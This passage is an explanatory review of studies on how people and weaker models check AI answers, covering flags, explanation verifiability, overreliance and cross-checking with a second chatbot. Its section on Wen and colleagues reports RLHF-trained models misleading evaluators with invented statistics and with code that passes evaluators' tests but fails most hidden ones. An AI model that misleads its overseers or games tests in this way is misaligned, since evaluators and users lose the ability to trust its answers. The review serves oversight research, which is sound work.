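A flag's usefulness depends on who receives it. An expert can check 62 answers much faster than 1,000. A non-expert may not know what to do with a flag that is wrong almost three times out of four, and could throw away good advice or learn to ignore the flags. They may also put too much trust in the unflagged answers, 8.8% of which are still wrong with the first editor.

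The flag can also go back to the author model, which is better placed to decide. Suppose, using invented figures, that it keeps 95% of its 45 right answers and fixes only a fifth of its 17 wrong ones. It loses about two right answers and gains about three, which is a tiny benefit, but the loss could have been much larger if the first editor had replaced those answers itself. The risk is that the author model changes right answers in response to bad criticism.

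None of the studies above directly compares flagging with rewriting. It would be reasonable to let the weaker model change spelling and layout but only flag doubtful facts. Ordinary software can then compare the two versions and undo any change outside the passages the model was allowed to edit. This would catch the change in clip spacing from 40 cm to 400 cm, even if nobody knew the correct spacing.

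## Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

A flag helps only when the weaker model has noticed an error. If it misses one, the reader can still look for it in the answer's explanation. Suppose the author model recommends too thin a cable to a homeowner and shows its calculation. An arithmetic error, or the words "in open air", might reveal the mistake. But a fluent calculation might just make the homeowner more confident in the wrong size.

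*Error verifiability* is how well an answer's explanation lets a reader tell whether the answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* measures it using three small models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as readers. They judged seven models' answers to mathematics and factual questions. The seven ranged from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to xAI's Grok-4.

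### Scoring an explanation

Each rater judged the answers under two conditions. In one, it had only the question and the answer, and could think for up to 256 tokens before deciding. In the other, it also had the explanation but had to reply yes or no at once. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then calculated the share of each group that the rater judged correctly with the explanation. The balanced score is the unweighted average of those four shares.

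It would be simpler to count how many of all the answers the rater judges correctly, but that rewards blind acceptance. Suppose an author model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. One rater accepts anything that comes with an explanation, and another reads carefully. (Apart from the 90%, the numbers are invented.)

| Group | Answers | Blind rater judges correctly | Careful rater judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
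| Right, accepted without the explanation | 800 | 100% | 95% |
| Right, rejected without it | 100 | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong, rejected without it | 40 | 0% | 85% |
| Wrong, accepted without it | 60 | 0% | 50% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 90% | 89.4% |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The blind rater scores slightly higher across all answers, although it catches none of the 100 errors and the careful rater catches 64. The balanced score correctly ranks the careful rater higher. On that score, the blind rater gets 0.5, the same as a rater that tossed a coin, and a rater that was always correct would get 1.

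### A check against students

To test whether the small models judge as people do, the researchers gave 40 competition mathematics problems to 19 undergraduates. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one, had up to four minutes for each, and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. These percentages fit 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152. A difference of four judgements could easily be chance, but it is striking that a full worked solution did not measurably help them.

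These results are not evidence about novices, because students could take part only if they first judged at least four of five competition problems correctly, plus an easier one. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone, so they had little need of an explanation. The homeowner, who cannot calculate a cable size, might gain more from an explanation or be more easily misled by it.

When the small models answered immediately, the explanation raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. But the 55.0% is low by design, because the researchers chose the problems so that a rater had misjudged about half of them without the explanation.

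With explanations, the raters' agreement with the students was 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. The paper calls this high, though many researchers would call it moderate. The raters did better, at 90.8%, when they could think before judging an explanation, so the main results apply more to a quick reader than a careful one.

### What training improved

The researchers followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages of training. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that raters caught when they had the explanation.

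| Stage | Accuracy | Balanced score | Caught, if accepted without the explanation | Caught, if rejected without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| After learning from example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 |

In the first training step, the models learned from example answers, and the balanced score rose for both models on all four tests. Most of the increase came from right answers, whose explanations became better at persuading raters to accept them. Accuracy kept rising after that step, but the balanced score had changed by less than 0.05 in either direction by the final model. The paper's conclusion that training raises accuracy but leaves verifiability flat or worse therefore understates the benefit of the first step.

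In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to write more like the one that people (or another model) preferred. Before this training, the model's explanations led raters to catch 72% of the wrong GSM8K answers they had accepted without an explanation. After it, they caught 60%. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all of a model's writing more fluent, which removes the clumsy wording that had helped raters spot wrong answers.

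This is plausible, but the mistakes Tulu still made after preference training may simply have been harder to catch, however it explained them. It got 82% of the problems right after the training, compared with 66% before, so it had probably stopped making its easier mistakes. Sorting answers by the rater's judgement without the explanation only partly corrects for this difference in difficulty.

The size of the fall from 0.717 to 0.602 is also uncertain. The final Tulu model scores 0.656 on this group here but 0.506 in the paper's comparison of seven models, a larger gap than the fall itself. The direction may be more reliable, because the same group became harder to catch in six of the eight combinations of model and test, though the other falls were all smaller.

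### The most accurate models

The comparison of seven models shows a clearer pattern. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Author model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K score | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 score | MMLU accuracy | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 | 56.3% | 0.654 |
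| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 | 62.4% | 0.629 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 | 62.8% | 0.648 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 | 71.6% | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 | 83.3% | 0.563 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 | 77.1% | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 | 71.2% | 0.639 |

The most accurate models tended to score lowest, but there were exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on MATH500, and Qwen3-8B scored highest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw confident wrong answers from models.

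The low scores come almost entirely from wrong answers. On GSM8K, when raters read the explanations, they caught 60% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B that they had accepted without them, but only 7% of those from DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that reviewers catch fewer of a strong model's errors.

This doesn't show that better models write more persuasive explanations. Their mistakes are probably on harder problems, and they make so few that the scores rest on little data. DeepSeek-V3 got only 1.5% of a 200-problem MATH500 sample wrong. With so few wrong answers, any errors in the answer key would also affect the scores more. The raters are probably better at these tasks than the smallest models that wrote the explanations and worse than the largest, so the gap in ability between writer and rater also varies. Whatever the cause, a homeowner using the strong model gets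 fewer wrong answers, but its explanations do less to reveal them.

### Comparing wrong answers to the same questions

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to study the effect of training on a model's wrong answers. To isolate that effect, they compared answers from before and after training on questions the model got wrong both times. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that get high ratings from people or from a scoring model that predicts people's ratings.

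In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a scoring model built from ratings of such arguments and once with a scoring model built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, programming, a different 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

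Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to questions about a passage, with three minutes for each answer. They had the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

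| Task | Increase in answers approved (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, scored on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the models were barely more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Reduced effort by the evaluators cannot explain it either, since they used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

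Before training, a wrong argument was often easy to spot, for instance because it started in favour of one option and ended in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One argument cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator accepted them as proof.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, the program written after training passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

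### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The scoring models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not reward a true argument over a false one that sounded good. The author model received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

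Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

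They found that about 30% of the programming problems were also cut off, but they did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so. The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either.

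Wen and colleagues produced models that misled real people more often, and nobody has challenged those judgements. But a company that gives its scoring model the source document may never see the effect. The result is most relevant where the scorer cannot check the answer, as when a weaker model rates a stronger one on questions beyond its ability.

A smaller test by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they rewarded only answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The explanations for the passage questions did not become convincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". Rewarding correctness alone therefore does not teach a model to explain itself well, as Kirchner and colleagues also found.

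### Rewording an explanation and adding information to it

Having another model rewrite an explanation might expose an error that the original hides. *Justified or Just Convincing?* tested several types of rewrite that left the final answer unchanged. Three changed only the style, by numbering the steps, making the wording more precise or cutting repetition.

In the fourth, *reflect-and-rephrase*, the rewriting model compares the original with several other answers by the same author model, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. In the fifth, *oracle-rephrase*, the rewriting model lists every claim in the explanation, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each one, and the rewriting model adds a visible note wherever a claim is wrong or impossible to verify.

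The table gives the range of changes in the balanced score for three small author models. Tulu3.1-8B did the rewriting.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three changes of style | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other answers | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
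| Outside fact-checking | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing the style lowered the score for every model on GSM8K. A neater version of a wrong calculation contains the same error and may look more trustworthy.

Comparing answers worked for mathematics because mathematical mistakes often differ from one attempt to the next. If four attempts at the cable calculation give 10 mm² and one gives 6 mm², at least one must be wrong, and the rewriting model can look for the step where they diverge. For Tulu on GSM8K, among wrong answers that raters had accepted without the explanation, comparing answers raised the share caught from 42% to 61%.

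On factual questions, a disagreement doesn't show which claim is true, and a model may repeat the same false claim in every attempt. Fact-checking adds knowledge that the author and the rewriter lack. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, fact-checking raised the share of such errors caught from 29% to 51%.

Both successful methods add a second opinion to the explanation, much like the flags and critiques discussed earlier. They also take a lot of computation, since one requires several extra answers and the other requires a strong model to check every claim. The first method also wouldn't help the homeowner if every answer had overlooked the insulation.

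### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

An easier approach is to have the author model sound unsure when it is unsure. The same paper ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence: the probabilities it gave to its own words, a confidence score it stated when asked, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. The researchers then rewrote the least confident answers to sound uncertain, varying the share of answers rewritten from none to all.

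These small models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed a warning. The best result usually came from rewriting either all the answers or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If the confidence measures had picked out the wrong answers, rewriting only some answers would have worked best.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, got a more encouraging result with people. They showed 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o-mini had answered trivia questions.

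The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations left out.

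People were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure of. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, and people may reasonably expect a chatbot to do better.

In a second experiment, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", which the researchers assigned regardless of how confident the model was. They then simulated an honest model by keeping only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In that subset, people made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

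Two things may explain why matched wording helped here but not in the other study. The models' confidence was informative on these questions, which the researchers had chosen to cover the full range from unsure to sure. People also gave probabilities, so a hedge could lower their estimate a little, whereas the small models had to answer yes or no, so a hedge mattered only if it changed the verdict.

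### Longer explanations and surer readers

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the phrase about confidence, in about nine words.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two. Steyvers and colleagues think people were treating length itself as a sign of quality.

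This complicates the case against having a weaker model shorten a stronger one's answer. If a reader cannot follow the reasoning, a shorter version may remove some unjustified confidence and little else. However, these explanations supported one answer to a test question and contained no conditions that the reader could check, such as whether the cable runs through insulation. Leaving out a condition like that would still do harm.

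The multiple-choice participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. In the cases where they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at judging the model's answers on it.

Matching the phrases to the model's confidence did not improve the participants' own answers either. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to replace it with a better one. The warning might be more useful to the homeowner, who can ask an electrician about a doubtful cable size before buying.

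## People using AI answers outside their own knowledge

Researchers use the word *overreliance* for accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A homeowner who distrusts chatbots may still buy the cable a chatbot recommends, because checking the answer would take all day.

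Experts also run out of time to check answers, but non-experts have other difficulties. The homeowner has no cable size of their own to compare with the model's. They don't know which parts of the answer are most likely to be wrong, and nothing on the screen shows that the answer leaves out a condition about insulation.

### Having an answer of one's own

People who guess before reading an AI's answer have something to compare it with. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people in Japan do this for 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone described in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made a prediction, read an AI's prediction and explanation, then gave a final answer. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. Participants' first predictions were right 64% of the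 time.

When people with one AI adviser disagreed with it on a yes-or-no question, their final answer was right between 46% and 54% of the time, depending on the task, which is about as good as tossing a coin. They knew that one of the two answers was wrong, but they didn't know enough to tell which.

Knowing the subject seems to help, though not reliably. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online, both making decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only its verdict, the online participants followed it into error significantly more often than the tutors did. Without any AI suggestion, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors' experience may have helped them mainly to resist bad advice. Their advantage was no longer significant when the AI also explained its reasoning in writing, but it returned when the AI highlighted parts of the text as well.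 Overall, written reasoning increased overreliance.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

People who ask for medical advice often don't know which of their symptoms matter or which suggested diagnosis to take seriously. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this problem with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

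The Oxford-based researchers gave each participant one of three chatbots or put them in a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the relevant medical conditions.

The table shows how well the models did when given the full scenario directly, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the case to them.

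| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If chatbot users named a relevant condition a third of the time, the control group did so about 47% of the time.

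### Where the conversations failed

Some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know what is important. The homeowner is in the same position if they never mention the loft.

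Participants also sometimes left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Picking from the model's suggestions at random would have been almost as accurate, so participants evidently had little sense of which ones to doubt.

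The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each answer might have looked reasonable to someone who never saw the other.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that named five conditions had more chances to be right than a person who named one. The gap was smaller for the course of action, where only one choice was allowed. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

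A company cannot easily avoid testing on real people. When GPT-4o played the patient and consulted the same three models, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. GPT-4o's results on each scenario did not predict the participants' results for naming conditions, and predicted them only weakly for choosing a course of action. This is a reason to be cautious about the studies of explanations that used small models as readers.

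### What careful users did differently

Overreliance also shows in how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they did three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend the errors if challenged.

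| Task | What a user could check against | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | Common sense | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons |
| Summarise a 700-word science article | The article | 11 altered facts |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | A web search | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices |

For the summary and trip tasks, overreliance was the share of planted errors that appeared in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

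People with low overreliance often began by reading the task without consulting the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read its answer once and then ranked the items on their own, while others went back to it for each item. In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

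Only people with high overreliance paused, wrote a follow-up question and then accepted the chatbot's answer anyway. Their questions were often good, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". This group had only nine people, but it shows why doubting an answer is not enough if the person consults only the model that gave it.

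These are correlations, and part of the link is almost automatic. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will keep most of the planted errors, and a short itinerary with few facts will contain few of them even if its writer checked nothing. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have pushed people to copy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure and low motivation could produce the same behaviour. Still, making people read the task first would be easy, and a company could test whether it reduces overreliance.

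### Source passages or an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to help non-experts check an answer: showing them the evidence behind it and showing them a model's explanation. It used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Eighty people judged claims, half of them true, that others had written to be hard to verify. One group had no help, one read ten Wikipedia passages, and one read GPT-3.5's explanation, based on the same passages, of why the claim was true or false. GPT-3.5's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

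| Help | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People were almost equally accurate overall with explanations and with passages, and explanations took them less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. Some said they trusted the explanations because they knew nothing about the subject. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

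One other group read an argument for each side, and another read both the passages and the explanation. Both groups were less likely to accept wrong explanations than the group that read only the explanation, but neither was more accurate overall than the group that read only the passages.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 162 members of the public and a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B. Participants checked facts that the model had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible false ones. Each participant received either the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, or an explanation by the model.

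The paper reports average accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. Since about 30% of the answers were wrong, the other rates follow by arithmetic:

| Help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 11% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 9% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 40% | 21% | 25 |

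People who were given the explanation accepted nearly every answer. Because most answers were right, their overall accuracy was 80.8%, which was not significantly lower than the 85.7% of people given the full article. But they caught about half as many errors, which a company that measured only accuracy would have missed.

People given the three paragraphs were quicker than those given the full article, and they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Averaging accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong answers gave 82% in both groups, so the paragraphs did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

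For complex answers, such as lists and summaries, people with the explanation were less accurate than people with the full article. For short answers, such as a location, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. The gap on complex answers is consistent with omissions being hard to notice, since people need the source to see what is missing from a list.

### Warnings, citations and other cues

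Many products just warn users that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies provide. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and acting on it. A warning can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. In one experiment it cites, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its diagnostic advice.

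Some cues made people accept less AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. The review describes a study in which Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic and estimation questions with AI advice. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally became no better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Some people grew more confident after a bad decision.

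In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible contradictions were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues think sources work because they make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete. But a citation only helps if someone opens it, and the homeowner would also have to understand the wiring regulations it leads to.

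Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising. In work by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions improved error detection on three kinds of task. They give non-experts some of an expert's sense of which claims are risky. The homeowner's app could display a warning that its cable sizes are often wrong for loft installations. But the company would first have to discover this weakness, and the evidence is limited. None of the studies in the review varied the type of content to see whether people examine riskier kinds of claim more closely without such help.

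*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a more recent example of a change that affects how much people follow advice but not how well they judge it. The AI was right 75% of the time. Presenting its advice differently changed how often people followed it when it was right, but had no detectable effect on how often they overruled it when it was wrong.

The user does not always bear the consequences of a mistake. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. Customers could have found the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal did not treat that as an excuse.

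### Asking a second AI

Another option is to ask a different AI. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reported a survey in which 36% of UK business leaders said they did this, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. The survey came from GWI, a market-research firm that sells the kind of evidence its chief executive recommends, from "real people at scale". ITPro gives no sample size, so the 36% is a rough indication at best.

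Tsuchiya and Baba tested how advice from several AIs affects people's judgement. Advice from three AIs instead of one raised people's accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% when they predicted income, and from about 64% to 68% when they predicted whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. It did not significantly improve their predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend, and five AIs were no better than three on any task.

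The next table covers the cases in which a person's first answer differed from that of most of the three AIs.

| Task | Switched when the AIs were right: all agreed | One dissented | Kept own answer when the AIs were wrong: all agreed | One dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs agreed on a wrong income prediction, four out of five people who had been right gave up their answer. When one AI disagreed with the other two, many more people kept their correct answer, but people were also less likely to accept good advice, so the disagreement mostly made them follow the majority less. Giving more weight to unanimous advice is sensible if the advisers make different mistakes, but Goel and colleagues found that chatbots often make the same ones.

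Even two models with quite different weaknesses can agree for a bad reason. Suppose 1,000 homeowners ask one model about cable and then put the same question to another. The first is right 900 times. In 60 of its 100 errors, the homeowner left out the insulation, and the second model makes the same mistake because it received the same incomplete question. It repeats 4 of the other 40 errors by chance and agrees with 810 of the 900 right answers. (All these figures are invented.)

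The models then agree on 874 answers, of which 64 (7.3%) are wrong, only a little better than the 10% before asking the second model. If the second model had repeated only one in ten of the first model's errors, 1.2% of the agreed answers would be wrong. The experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that people often leave out information when they describe something they don't understand.

Agreement is also weak evidence if the second model has seen the first one's answer, because it may follow the same faulty reasoning, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the problem about primes. Asking the second model the original question in a new conversation avoids this. Describing the loft more fully would help with the missing insulation. Two chatbots that search the web may still find the same bad page.

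Disagreement between models is more useful. In the example, the models disagree on 126 answers, and the first model is wrong on 36 of them, or 29%. A homeowner who sees two different cable sizes therefore has a good reason to call an electrician, even though the first answer is usually right. A vote among more chatbots may not show which answer is correct. When Tsuchiya and Baba's five AIs split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

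### When AI help makes novices more accurate

Non-experts can still benefit from using AI. In the study by Si and colleagues, people with the model's explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% without help, even though the model was wrong on more than a fifth of the claims. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues also found a benefit, even with an unreliable assistant. In the Oxford study, some users noticed that the chatbot had gone off track and steered it back. One held back a piece of information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

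A better model should increase the average benefit of explanations. Based on the accuracy rates Si and colleagues report, people judge claims more accurately with explanations than with Wikipedia passages when the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. If the model were right on 95%, people would be right on about 84% of claims with explanations and 78% with passages. This assumes people react to a better model's explanations as they did to GPT-3.5's. They would still do worse with explanations than with passages on the 5% of claims the model got wrong.

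The apparent benefit also depends on what else people could have used. Si and colleagues found a clear gain over no help, but almost none over Wikipedia passages. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with people's usual sources and found no gain, and the chatbot users were worse at naming medical conditions. The homeowner will probably do better with a chatbot than by guessing, but not necessarily better than with the cable maker's table.

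### Adding a weaker model

None of these experiments had non-experts read a strong model's answer after a weaker model had reviewed or shortened it, and there may be no published study that did. Irons and colleagues come closest. They told the group that saw explanations that "a different AI" would check each answer, but GPT-OSS-20B wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the prompt asked it to justify the answer it was given. For some wrong answers, it explained why they were wrong instead. A reviewer with neutral instructions might have been more useful.

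The participants did not trust these explanations more than other people trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they did trust the AI that had written the *answers* more. They rated it 5.4 out of 7, while people with the full article rated it 4.1. Labelling an answer as checked by another model might have a similar effect. Blanchard and colleagues warn that marketing a tool as already vetted invites people not to check it.

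How much the label "checked" increases readers' trust could decide whether a weak reviewer helps at all. Suppose an author model gives 100 wrong answers, and readers would act on 60 of them (an invented figure) without a reviewer. A reviewer that rejects 17% of wrong answers lets 83 through. If the label makes readers act on more than 72% of those, they follow more wrong advice than they would with no reviewer. A reviewer that rejects 68% lets only 32 through, so readers follow less wrong advice even if they believe every one. An experiment could measure the label's effect by showing people the same answers with and without it and counting the right and wrong ones they accept. For shortened answers, it would also have to record whether readers ask about the conditions that the weaker model left out.
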